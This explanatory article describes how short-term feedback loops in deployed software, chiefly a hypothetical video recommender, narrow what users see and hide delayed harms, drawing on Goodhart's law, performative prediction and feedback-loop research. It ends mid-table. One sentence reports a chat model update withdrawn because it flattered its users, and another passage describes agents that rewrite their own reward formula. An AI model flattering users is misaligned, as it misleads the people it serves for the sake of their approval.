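# Feedback loops that reinforce short-term objectives in deployed software, and how to find their delayed effects

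## What a short-term feedback loop is

A feedback loop is a chain of cause and effect in which a system's output changes its later input. Much everyday software contains one. People respond to what a news feed, pricing program or chat assistant produces, and their responses shape the next version of the software. The loop is short-term when responses within minutes, days or weeks influence what the software does next but slower results do not. Such loops matter most in deployed systems, meaning software that real people or firms use, not software under test.

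A hypothetical app plays short videos one after another, and viewers swipe to skip. The app records how many seconds of each video each person watched, and every night the company retrains its model on that day's records. The next morning the model picks the videos with the longest predicted watch time. The records don't show whether viewers were glad they had watched a video an hour later.

### How the app learns

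The app's model is a recommender system, software that chooses which items each user sees, usually by predicting their response. The catalogue holds millions of videos, so the software first selects a few hundred candidates, often ones that people with similar histories watched. It then predicts how long the user would watch each one and plays them in order of predicted watch time.

Some feeds use reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it to favor those that score higher. In the app, an action is a choice of video and the score is the number of seconds watched. The designers decide whether the score counts only seconds spent on the current video, or also those watched over the whole evening or the following month.

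The people who run the app learn mostly from A/B tests, in which the company gives two versions of the product to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. Because the groups are random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the change. This conclusion applies only to the outcomes the company measured and the days on which it measured them, so the test can't show effects that appear later.

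### Objective, proxy and horizon

The company wants viewers to get something out of the app and to keep coming back for years. It can't put that into a nightly training run, so it uses minutes watched per day instead. Minutes watched becomes the objective, the quantity that the training (or a manager's instruction to a team) is meant to increase. It is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. An objective also has a horizon, which is how far ahead it counts results, and for minutes watched per day that is the end of the day.

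Companies do revise their proxies. In 2012, YouTube changed its ranking to favour watch time over clicks because viewers were clicking on videos and then abandoning them. The new proxy was better, and it took into account what viewers did until the end of the viewing, not just whether they clicked.

A delayed effect is a result of the system that appears after evaluation has ended, so whether an effect is delayed depends partly on how long the evaluation lasts. If viewers start to drift away after six weeks, a two-week test would miss the loss, but a six-month test would probably detect it.

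### Reinforcing and balancing feedback

Suppose a new viewer would enjoy prank clips and woodworking videos equally, but the first three woodworking videos she gets happen to be dull, and she swipes them away. Overnight the retrained model predicts a shorter watch time for woodworking, so the next day she gets less of it. That leaves less new data to correct the prediction, while data on pranks accumulates. A few dull videos can therefore determine what she sees months later. This is a reinforcing loop, a feedback loop that pushes further in the direction of the first change. Whether the change dies out or keeps growing depends on the loop gain, the fraction of a change that returns as further change after one round.

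A balancing loop counteracts the first change, as a thermostat does. In the app, boredom can have this effect. After forty prank videos, the viewer swipes away sooner, the predicted watch time falls, and the app shows other videos again. Engineers can also build a balancing loop deliberately, for instance by reserving a few places each day for videos the model has little data about.

Most deployed systems contain both kinds of loop, and delay (the time between a cause and its effect) strongly affects how they combine. If the viewer tires of pranks within a day, the feed corrects itself. If she takes four months to tire of them and then deletes the app, the correction comes after some 120 rounds of retraining, and she no longer supplies the data the model would need to learn from it.

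Engineers call reinforcing feedback "positive" and balancing feedback "negative", whether the result is good or bad. A reinforcing loop can do good. For example, a viewer who lingers on one decent woodworking video gets more of them and may take up woodworking.

### Three loops at different speeds

Nightly retraining is the fastest of three feedback loops in the app. Each round takes hours to days and requires no human decision. An engineer who checks on it sees averages over millions of viewers, which don't reveal that one person is no longer shown woodworking videos.

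A company's product testing forms another loop, with each cycle taking a few weeks. A product team tries a change, such as starting the next video automatically, runs an A/B test for two weeks, and keeps the change if minutes watched went up. The next test starts from the resulting product. This loop doesn't require machine learning, and it would continue even if the company froze its model. It also occurs in products very different from a feed. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in such tests, but the company withdrew it within days because the chat model flattered its users. Each change that a team keeps may look harmless during its own two-week test, but no test compares the product before and after twenty such changes unless someone deliberately sets one up.

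The slowest loop runs through competitors and takes months to years. A rival sees the app grow, copies automatic play, and grows too. The first company may then lose viewers if it removes the feature, even if its own staff have come to think it was a mistake. Once every app has automatic play, examiners also have no similar group of viewers without it to use as a comparison.

The harm may take longer than any of these. For example, makers of woodworking videos might slowly lose their audience and stop filming. This could take three years to become obvious. By then the company would have retrained the model about a thousand times and run dozens of tests, so it would be hard to trace the loss to any one of them. The delayed effect could also be a benefit, or there could be none, and a short test is no better at detecting either case.

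### Where the idea comes from

The observation that a remedy can help at first and hurt later is much older than recommender systems. Jay Forrester, a professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made it about companies and cities in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971). Forrester collected the policies that people in an organisation said they were following, wrote them into a computer model, and ran the model forward. The policies were often sufficient to produce the trouble they were supposed to cure, which then led people to redouble them.

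Forrester's main example was low-cost housing in poor city districts. In his model, new housing draws in more people than the district has jobs for and takes up land on which employers could have built. Incomes fall, the district looks needier, and the pressure for more low-cost housing rises. He generalized from cases like this that a policy that improves matters within five to ten years usually degrades the system after ten. He also said, though people quote this less often, that a policy with good long-run results may make things worse at the start. A two-week test of the video app can therefore pass a change that does slow damage or reject one whose benefits would have appeared in a year.

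Forrester's essay is good evidence that loops with delays can produce this pattern, but it gives an examiner very little evidence of how often they do, and so little reason to accept the word "usually" in the rule. His models rested on a structure he assumed rather than estimated from historical data, and he wrote that a model is "only as good as the expertise which lies behind its formulation". In one run of his world model, in which dwindling natural resources hold back industry, population stops rising by 2020, but actual world population kept rising.

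Forrester wrote about timing. Two other writers, of whom the economist Charles Goodhart is the better known, wrote about what happens to a measure when people use it to guide their decisions. The British monetary authorities changed how they managed money in 1971, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of his original paper, calls the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Goodhart presented the original in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia lists it as the first paper to refer to "Goodhart's Law". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the law from the original, which says that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

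Goodhart tells the story behind his law in a first-person account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018) without giving its origin. To control inflation, each central bank targeted the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash could explain some of that, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had targeted. Goodhart adds that he meant the law as a humorous aside and based it on "just some limited empirical observation". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997, according to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*.

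Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate their programmes, arguably came first. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented in Hungary in 1974, Campbell argued that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to monitor. The second effect is more serious. In the app's case, it means that the videos and the viewing would change, in addition to the count of minutes watched becoming inaccurate.

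Campbell's examples come from office work and schools. When an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff held quick and useless interviews. A more sensible measure, the number of people they placed in jobs, still distorted their work by drawing effort to the easiest cases and away from the people who most needed help. In Texarkana, outside contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought that such tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching but lost that value once they became the goal. He called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal", though he took it seriously.

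### Why a proxy fails under pressure

Goodhart and Campbell reported a pattern without spelling out its mechanics. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, and all of them fit the video app. The simplest needs only an imperfect measure. Write the proxy as

M = G + error,

where G is the goal, here the real value of a video to the viewer, and M is its watch time on the same scale. Whoever picks the videos with the highest M picks high values of G and also large errors. If value and error vary independently, equally widely and along a bell curve, then a video that scores 10 points above average on M lies on average only 5 points above on G. The choice still does some good. It does half as much as the figures promise.

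The other mechanisms can do real damage. The relationship between the measure and the goal may hold in the ordinary range but fail at the extremes. A viewer who watches twenty minutes a day probably likes the app more than one who watches five, but someone who watches six hours a day may be doing so because they can't sleep. The company may also raise the measure directly, as when autoplay keeps running after the viewer has put the phone down. Finally, people with their own aims respond to the measure. Video makers who realize that watch time counts will delay the ending of a ten-second joke for a full minute.

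A single choice based on a poor proxy is enough to cause these effects, even without a loop. A loop repeats the choice every night, starting from the previous night's result. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that these effects matter more as more power goes into raising the proxy, so a proxy that is good enough for one decision may fail when the decision is repeated a thousand times.

### The two questions for an examiner

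Anyone examining such a system first has to find out whether the loop narrows it. In the app, narrowing would mean that viewers get a smaller range of videos, or that the product team is willing to try a smaller range of changes, centered on whatever raised minutes watched. Some narrowing is harmless, since a viewer who cares only for chess loses little when prank videos disappear. The examiner therefore has to find out what dropped out and whether anyone would have wanted it.

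Harm from such a loop can go unnoticed, because minutes watched can rise just as fast when viewers are tiring of the app but have not yet left as when they are getting more of what they value. To tell these cases apart, the company needs evidence beyond the objective itself, either from a survey that asks people months later whether their time was well spent or from a holdout group. A holdout group is a set of randomly chosen users whom the company keeps off a change for comparison, often for months or years. If a company has neither, the absence of reported harm is very weak evidence that there is none.

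## Tracing where a system's output returns as its input

An examiner needs to know which loops a system has before judging whether any of them narrows it. To find the loops, the examiner can follow each of the system's outputs until it returns as input or leaves no further trace.

### The mapping procedure

The examiner begins by listing every output, meaning anything the system produces that a person or another program can react to. Besides ordering videos, the video app shows view counts, sends notifications, pays creators, stores a predicted watch time for each video it considers, and gives managers a weekly chart of minutes watched. The examiner also counts leaving a video out as an output, because a viewer can't respond to a video she never saw.

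For each output, the examiner asks who reacts to it, what record the reaction leaves, and who or what reads that record. The app may add the reaction to the training data for the next model. It may also use the reaction in ranking straight away, for example by adding pranks to tonight's candidates because the viewer watched one this morning. This second loop would continue even if the company stopped retraining the model. Reactions can also affect product decisions, when a manager reads the weekly chart and decides what to build.

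Some effects never return to the system as input. If the app keeps a viewer awake until two in the morning, and her tiredness doesn't show up in anything the company reads, there is no loop. The examiner should still record the effect, because nothing inside the company will correct it without a return path.

*Representation Curriculum* (2026), a paper on ranking, describes the path through training as a chain:

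π(t) → D(t) → π(t+1)

Here π(t) is the ranking policy used in round t, D(t) is the log of what people did with the items it showed them, and π(t+1) is the policy engineers train on that log. The paper separates inputs that describe an item from inputs that depend on its past exposure, and an examiner can sort the app's inputs the same way. For example, a video's length doesn't depend on how often the app shows it, but its average watch time comes only from viewers the app selected to see it, so average watch time marks a return path.

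How the company turns a response into a training example also matters. Short-video systems often count a video as relevant if the viewer watched more than half of it, which favors shorter videos, according to *Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* (2025). If a company used the same viewing records but trained on seconds watched, it would push makers towards longer videos.

Finally, the examiner notes how long each path takes. Nightly retraining is slow by the standards of some large companies. *Monolith* (2022) describes a ByteDance recommender that continues training on live user actions after deployment and sends updated parameters to the serving machines on a schedule. One model can have several delays. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes a design with small local updates within the hour, a synchronization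 of the whole model every hour, and full retraining that may come after days or weeks.

A single log can also feed more than one part of a system. *TAGR* (2026) describes live-stream advertising at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, in a system that serves more than 400 million people a day. One model generates candidates and another estimates their value, and both train on the same stream of user responses. The map needs an arrow from that stream to each model, because the responses change how candidates are valued as well as which ones are generated.

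### Five places where a decision can return

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops by the part of the decision process they affect. The process starts when a person arrives from the wider population. She has a characteristic that nobody can observe directly, such as an interest in woodworking. The system observes features, such as her viewing history. A model trained on past features and outcomes then predicts an outcome, such as whether she will watch a video, and the system uses the prediction to make a decision. Later, the system observes the actual outcome. The decision can change who arrives, the person, the features, the outcome or the model, which gives five types of loop.

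In a sampling loop, the decision changes who uses the system next time. If speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, some of them stop using it, and the next model trains on data with an even larger share of native speakers. This adds to representation bias, in which the data don't reflect the population. A machine learning (ML) model loop adds to the same bias, but here the decision controls whose outcomes enter the training data. A lender learns about repayment only from the people it lent to, and the video app gets data about woodworking only from viewers it showed woodworking videos.

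An individual feedback loop changes the person the system acts on, as when a news recommender shifts a reader's political opinion. This contributes to historical bias, in which the data describe people accurately but earlier unfair decisions helped make those people the way they are.

A feature loop changes only a person's observable description. When a borrower repays a loan, her credit score rises, whether or not she has become more reliable. In an outcome loop, the decision changes the result that the model predicts. For example, a lender who charges a risky applicant more interest makes default more likely. Both loops can contribute to measurement bias, in which the recorded data are a worse guide to the underlying characteristic for some people or groups than for others.

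Some of these types can be hard to tell apart. A viewer whose history fills up with pranks may have come to like them, or she may have just watched what was on offer. The log looks the same in both cases, but a more varied feed would quickly correct the record only if her taste hadn't changed. Pagan and colleagues describe a similar problem with what they call adversarial loops, in which people respond strategically to the system. A student who studies to meet a college's admission rule changes her real preparation, while one who only drills for the entrance test changes just a feature the college measures.

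Whether a feedback loop does harm depends on more than its type. In a simulated recommender with 1,000 users and one video, Pagan and colleagues gave one group less interest in the video than the other and let users leave if they didn't receive it. New users arrived in proportion to each group's current share, and the less interested group fell from 504 users to 89. In another run, a feature loop supplied new observations that corrected the system's initially low estimate of one group's interest. These results depend heavily on the rules the researchers chose, such as immediate departure, so they are evidence of what each loop can do but little evidence of how often it does so.

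The researchers checked their classification against 24 papers, many of them about fairness, and found a place for every example. Baumann (2025) reprints it in a doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, and notes that many fairness audits examine a model's outputs at a single point in time. Baumann was joint first author of the original paper, so the thesis adds no independent support. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), who had no part in the original, use the same types in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works. This shows that other researchers find the vocabulary usable, but not that it helps examiners find more loops.

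Fybish and Susnjak also point to loops that make a prediction fail. A hospital predicts that a patient will probably return soon after discharge and arranges extra care, which prevents the return. The record then shows a patient who looked high-risk and did well. If the record omits the extra care, a model retrained on it could learn that such patients don't need that care.

### Direct and hidden loops

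Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish loops that stay within one system from loops that pass through others. They all worked at Google and drew on their experience maintaining such software. They give examples but don't count how often either kind occurs. In a direct loop, a model influences which data it is later trained on, as the video app's model does every night. Engineers can weaken the loop by choosing some items at random or by shielding part of the data from the model's influence.

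In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other indirectly, through their effects on the world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. When the reviews improve, people click on different products, and the product system's behavior changes even though its team didn't modify it. The systems can belong to different companies. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment firms with separate models for predicting share prices, where an improvement or a bug in one firm's model may change what the other firm buys.

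Suppose a separate model in the video app picks which comments appear under each video. A funny comment makes viewers linger, the app records the extra seconds as time spent on the video, and the feed shows the video to more people, who write more comments. Each team could describe its own system accurately and still leave out this loop. To find it, the examiner can list every system that acts on each group of people and every system that reads their behavior. Any two systems that both act on and learn from the same viewers could form a hidden loop.

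### The release process as a loop

The map should also include the product team's cycle of metric, test, launch and new baseline. The examiner has to add this loop separately because Pagan and colleagues' five types all begin with a decision about a person.

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop at YouTube, where AI agents built on Google's Gemini language models do much of the work of improving the ranking model. One agent runs every five minutes to propose changes to the model, train them and score them on logged data. Another runs once a day, selects candidates for live A/B tests and writes the results into a shared journal. The system's output returns as its input when the journal becomes part of both agents' instructions in the next round. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the final metrics. Google's own figures are on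 the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with roughly one to ten under the manual process.

The agents can also rewrite the reward, the formula that determines which user responses count as success. In one launch, an agent analyzed user logs and added a signal for whether the user was actively engaging with content on the site. Past users' behavior thus helped set the objective for future users. An examiner who treated the objective as a fixed setting would miss this feedback path.

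The agent's proposals could also become less varied. Wang and colleagues found that without instructions to explore, the agent drifted into minor tuning, such as trying a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11. This may come more from the language model than from the loop. *RecHarness* (2026) lists three systems besides YouTube's in which agents develop recommenders in a closed loop.

The training loop also runs during each test. Companies may pool the data from both groups and use it to retain the models for both versions. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) examines this practice. Suppose the new version of the video app shows more woodworking and viewers enjoy it. Their records enter the shared log, and overnight the old version also learns to show more woodworking. This improves the old version, so the test understates the benefit of the new one.

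Brennan and colleagues call this distortion symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), and report finding it in a large test on a global recommender system. Separating the versions' data reduces the bias but leaves each version with less to train on, and complete separation is often infeasible, according to *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025).

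### Where to draw the boundary

An examiner could follow most paths outwards almost indefinitely, so they have to decide where to stop. Sculley and colleagues suggest asking for "the transitive closure of all data dependencies", which means listing every data source, then every source those draw on, until no new ones turn up. This is a sound minimum, but it would miss the two investment firms, whose models needn't exchange any data directly.

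A narrow boundary can also make activity that has only moved look like a gain. In one YouTube launch that Wang and colleagues report, the metric for the part of the site under test rose by 0.12 percent, while the metric for YouTube as a whole did not change significantly (the estimate was −0.02 percent). An examiner who mapped only that part of the site would record an improvement without asking whether some of the activity had moved from elsewhere on YouTube.

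A wide boundary includes links that nobody can test. For example, no company can randomly assign its rivals to copy a feature or leave it alone. Creators and users on short-video platforms also adapt over time, as *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) points out, so the effect of a change may drift. Uncertainty also accumulates along a chain. An examiner who is 80 percent sure of each of five independent links should be only about 33 percent sure that all five hold.

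A workable compromise is to stop tracing at the last point where the company could change something or the examiner could get data, and to list the paths beyond it as untested. For the video app, the trace would include the video makers, because the company holds their upload records, but not rival apps. A regulator that can demand records from several firms could trace further.

### The finished map

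For example, if the app pays makers by the minute watched, they will adjust the length and subject of their videos. The new videos enter the catalogue from which the app draws its candidates, which closes the loop. Makers might lengthen a joke within weeks, but a woodworking channel might not give up for three years. The makers would notice these effects first, perhaps along with the staff who answer their emails.

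The examiner fills in the rest of the table the same way. For one row, the examiner assumes that another team copies the predicted watch times to decide which videos to send alerts about.

| Output | What it changes | Where it returns | How long that takes | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of videos | What the viewer watches and skips | Training data | One day | Engineers, but only as averages |
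| Order of videos | The viewer's recent history | Ranking, through the choice of candidates | Minutes to hours | Nobody, unless someone follows individual feeds |
| Videos left out | What the viewer has a chance to respond to | Training data, as a gap | One day, then for as long as the gap lasts | Nobody, unless the app records what it passed over |
| Feed as a whole | Which viewers stay | Training data and the groups in later A/B tests | Weeks to months | Analysts who study departures |
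| View counts and payments | Length and subject of new videos | Catalogue | Weeks to years | Makers, then the staff who deal with them |
| Minutes watched in an A/B test | Which version the team launches | Product decision and next baseline | About two weeks | Product team |
| Stored predictions | Which videos the alerts promote | Training data, as extra viewing | One to two days | Neither team, unless the log gives the source of each view |
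| The app's commercial success | Which features rivals copy | Viewers' expectations and later product decisions | Months to years | Outside analysts; untested |

The product team is the only group in the last column that regularly sees a result and has the power to act on it. Staff who hear from discouraged makers or study departures may have no say over the objective. Some paths have no observer, and the examiner should arrange measurements for those first. Once the examiner has estimates of each path's strength, the map can also provide the structure for a simulation of the kind *Long-Term Risks in ML Systems* describes.

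### Signs of an incomplete map

Interviews and design documents reveal only the paths that somebody already knows about, so the examiner should check the map against other records, such as access records listing the programs that read the model's predictions. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumer" for a system that uses a model's output without declaring it, and they warn that such systems can create hidden loops. Engineers under deadline pressure tend to use whatever signal is most convenient. If the access records contain readers that the map lacks, the map is incomplete. If the company keeps no access records, nobody can tell whether the map is missing any readers.

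The training log may also have gaps. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) notes that logs contain only what a deployed system showed, filtered further by whether users engaged. The examiner should check whether the app also records the candidate videos it didn't show. Without that record, the examiner may be unable to distinguish a viewer who ignores woodworking videos from one who hasn't been shown any for months. Even with it, nobody knows how the viewer would have responded to the missing videos unless the app shows some of them at random.

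Sculley and colleagues also recommend comparing predicted outcomes with observed ones in separate slices of the data. A sudden gap suggests that something outside the map has changed. A close match is less informative, because an outcome loop can produce one. In Pagan and colleagues' simulation of such a loop, recommending the video made users more likely to click on it, and withholding it made them less likely to. The retrained model learned these altered click rates, and its predictions settled about 0.2 away from users' real interest on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing predictions with clicks would miss this error, so the examiner would need a separate measure of interest, such as a survey, to find the loop.

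## Working out whether the loop amplifies and what it gives up

A map shows where a system's output can return as input, but not how strongly each loop acts or what people lose as the system moves towards its objective. The examiner needs an estimate of the loop gain to judge the strength. Judging the loss requires knowing what the objective leaves out, and whether raising the objective uses up attention or effort that the omitted things also need.

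### Loop gain

Suppose an error in the video app's model gives prank videos 2 percentage points more of the feed than they would otherwise get. Viewers watch some of the extra pranks, and that night's training raises the share further. If the second rise is half the size of the first, the loop gain g is 0.5. When each later rise is again g times the one before, a first tilt d grows towards

d + gd + g²d + … = d/(1 − g)

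provided that g is below 1. The 2 points become 4 at a gain of 0.5 and 20 at a gain of 0.9, but the larger total takes much longer to appear.

| Loop gain | Tilt after ten further rounds (points) | Where it settles (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 13.7 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 17.2 | 40 |
| 1 | 22.0 | Grows until something saturates |
| 1.1 | 37.1 | Grows until something saturates |

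Saturation could mean that pranks fill the whole feed or that the viewers who dislike them have left. After ten rounds, a loop that will settle at 40 points looks much like one that will never settle. Ten rounds of nightly retraining take ten days, while ten two-week product tests take nearly five months.

The formula applies when the original error stays in place. At a gain of 0.5, if engineers fix the error after one night and each model learns only from the latest day's records, the tilt falls to 1 point, then to half a point, and keeps shrinking toward zero. The examiner should check whether the cause of a tilt is still present before projecting its growth.

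A balancing loop has a negative gain. If training adds 0.9 of the tilt each round while boredom removes 0.3, and both act within a day, the net gain is 0.6 and the 2 points settle at 5. If boredom instead responds to the feed of ten rounds earlier, the tilt climbs to about 13 points, falls to about 6 points below the starting level, and then rises to about 20. No real feed would follow these numbers exactly, but they show why an examiner can't simply add the gains of a fast loop and a slow one.

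### Estimating the gain of a real loop

The most direct way to estimate the gain is to disturb the loop and measure how much of the disturbance returns. The company could give a randomly chosen set of videos slightly more exposure for one day, remove the boost, and retrain. If the boost was 2 points and the videos have 1 point more exposure the next day than similar videos that weren't boosted, the gain is about 0.5. The comparison videos should come from a part of the catalogue where the boost didn't reduce exposure, because such a reduction would inflate the estimate.

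Small errors in estimating the gain matter when the gain is high. If the estimate is 0.9, give or take 0.05, an initial 2-point error could produce a final tilt of between 13 and 40 points. Using an average gain can also be misleading. If half the viewers have a gain of zero and the other half a gain of 0.95, the average gain is 0.475, and the formula predicts a final tilt of 3.8 points. The true average tilt is 21 points, because half the viewers stay at 2 and the others reach 40. It makes sense to measure newcomers separately, because their short histories give the model little other data.

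### When retraining settles

The same formula also appears in the mathematics of repeated retraining. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome. Its simplest example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast.

In the video app, the coin could stand for whether a viewer finishes a woodworking video. Suppose she would finish it 70 percent of the time without the model's influence, and each point the model predicts above 50 percent adds a quarter of a point to her chance, because the app plays the video earlier in the evening. If the model predicts 70 percent, she finishes the video 75 percent of the time. After retraining, the model predicts 75 percent, and she finishes it 76.25 percent of the time. With further retraining, the predictions settle at 76.7 percent, which is 20/(1 − 0.25) points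 above 50 percent. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point, because retraining on the data the model produces gives back the same model.

A real model has many parameters, and their general result depends on how three quantities compare:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The researchers measure the movement by the least average distance one would have to carry the data points to turn one dataset into the other.
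- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss (the error score that training reduces) changes when the data change.
- γ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A sharp curve holds the best model in place.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that when each of any two models is retrained on the data it produces, the distance between the retrained models is at most εβ/γ times the distance between the originals. This ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain. If it is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the same ratio.

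*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining is no longer guaranteed to converge if any of the three limits fails. Perdomo and colleagues built examples of such failures. In one, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts a half or more and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Traffic forecasts can behave this way, because a forecast of an empty road attracts drivers to it. A system that swings back and forth after each release may contain a balancing loop that overcorrects.

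A loop may still settle without the guarantee. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on 18,357 real credit records, simulating applicants who adjusted details such as their number of open credit lines to look less risky. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. A version that adjusted the model in small steps also settled at low sensitivities, although none of the sensitivities tested met the relevant theorem's condition, so the condition was stricter than necessary in those cases. The theorem is also hard to apply to a large recommender, because a neural network's loss doesn't normally have the single bowl shape that the proof requires. Its practical use is in finding ways to lower the gain, such as giving predictions less influence over what people see.

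### Why a settled loop may still be a bad one

A model can be stable, meaning that retraining no longer changes it, and still be a bad choice. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a problem in which the only stable model is the worst one available.

A small version of the problem has a model with one setting, θ, from −1 to 1. Releasing the model produces data equal to 0.8θ, and the loss is θ²/2 minus θ times the data, where lower is better. At θ = 1 the loss is −0.30. On the data from that release, a setting of 0.8 would score −0.32, so retraining appears to help. But releasing the new setting changes the data, and the actual loss is −0.19. The next retraining again appears to help and again makes the loss worse. After ten rounds the loss is close to zero, which is the worst that any setting can produce once it is released.

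Every step in this sequence passes a test on the latest data. The problem would show up only in a comparison between the original model and the current one, after each has had time to shape its own data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable models and the best models lie within a certain distance of each other, but Miller and colleagues pointed out that in many settings this distance is too large for the result to be useful.

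Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, *Performative Prediction*, explains why the problem is hard to notice. To check that a model is stable, a company only has to collect current data, train on them, and see whether the new model does better. To check that a model is the best one, the company would need to know what data other models would produce if released, which the current data generally don't show. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), predictions can also be well calibrated, matching the outcomes they cause even within many separate groups, and still have the highest possible loss.

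Another difficulty is that "best" in this literature refers to prediction error. In the woodworking example, the model with the lowest error after release predicts a 90 percent chance that the viewer will finish the video. She then finishes it only 80 percent of the time, so the prediction is 10 points too high. Its average squared error is still lower than that of the accurate stable model, 0.170 against 0.179, because her behavior has become more one-sided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between lowering error by learning what people do and lowering it by steering them towards something more predictable. Whether a system gains by steering its users needs a separate check.

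The basic theory also assumes that the data depend only on the model now in use, so releasing an old model again would bring back the old data. This is a reasonable approximation for a viewer's choices this evening, but it fails for slow effects such as the closure of a woodworking channel, which are often what an examiner is looking for. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions in which the data take time to respond, and researchers have proved convergence for some of these extensions too.

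### Interests that run to extremes

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, put the memory in the user. In their model, a person's interest in an item is a number that can rise or fall each time the system shows it, and the system degenerates when interests move without limit from where they began. In the simplest case the interest in the next round is

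next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

where k and b are constants. With g = 1 + k this is the gain formula again. For k between −2 and 0 the interest settles at b/(1 − g), and for k above 0 it grows exponentially, unless it happens to start exactly at the balance point.

Jiang and colleagues also proved results for interests that change partly by chance. An interest is degenerate in their weaker sense if it eventually exceeds any given limit, however briefly. Given unlimited time, even an interest that usually drifts back to the middle can do that. In the stronger sense, the interest leaves and never returns, which requires a steady push outwards at the extremes. An examiner should look for evidence of that push, because a viewer whose tastes are quite stable in practice could still be "degenerate" in the weaker sense.

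The researchers then simulated one user, 100 items and 5,000 rounds, with five items shown per round. A click changed the user's interest in an item by a small fixed amount, and a missing click changed it by the same amount in the other direction. They compared five ways of choosing items:

| Method | How it chooses | Speed of degeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Knows which items will increase interest fastest | Fastest |
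| Oracle | Knows the user's current interests exactly | Second |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item and picks the highest | Third |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Favors items with high click rates or few showings | Fourth |
| Random | Chooses at random | Slowest |

Every method except random choice quickly narrowed the feed and the user's strongest interests to about five items. The order in which the methods did this suggests that a more accurate model can make a harmful loop run faster, because it finds self-reinforcing items sooner. A team that reports only improved accuracy may therefore have raised the loop gain without noticing.

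The usual remedies gave mixed results. Adding a little random noise to the Oracle's choices made interests degenerate faster, because the random choices included strongly reinforcing items that the Oracle would have missed. Larger amounts of noise slowed the process. A bigger catalogue slowed degeneration under Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice, but it gave both Oracles more extreme items to choose from. The most reliable remedy was to keep adding new items and keep exploring, though this did not stop degeneration under the Oracles.

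An examiner should ask how the app chooses the items it uses for exploration, and check their effect over several rounds. The paper acknowledges that this is hard because the company can't see users' real interests, and that its model treats items and users as independent of one another.

### Patrols and the urn model

The app's data can become skewed by what the system observes, even if nobody's interests change. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this effect with an urn model from probability theory. Red and black balls in the urn represent recorded crimes in two areas. Each day someone draws a ball, and the police go to the area of that color. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with another of the same color if the police found a crime.

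If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random level, and the balls the urn started with determine how likely each level is. The police therefore never learn that the areas are alike. If the rates differ by only one percentage point, at 10 and 11 percent, the police end up going only to the area with the higher rate, with probability 1.

This result holds in the limit, which can take a very long time to approach. If the records start with 100 crimes in each area, then by a rough calculation that ignores chance, the busier area reaches 60 percent of patrols only after about 134,000 patrols. That would take more than 350 years at one patrol a day, though a large force could get there in a few years. The process is faster if records are removed over time. Ensign and colleagues simulated this using estimated drug-use rates for districts of Oakland, California,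 with each ball having a 1 percent chance of vanishing each day. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the district with the most recorded crime, although its correct share was 56.7 percent in one comparison and 61.0 percent in another.

The police also get reports from residents, which come in regardless of where patrols go. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the loop without removing it. An examiner can use their formula to calculate by how much. The table applies it to the areas with rates of 10 and 11 percent, and the gain is approximate.

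| Weight on residents' reports | Loop gain | Patrols sent to the quieter area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0% |
| One tenth | 0.82 | 37.6% |
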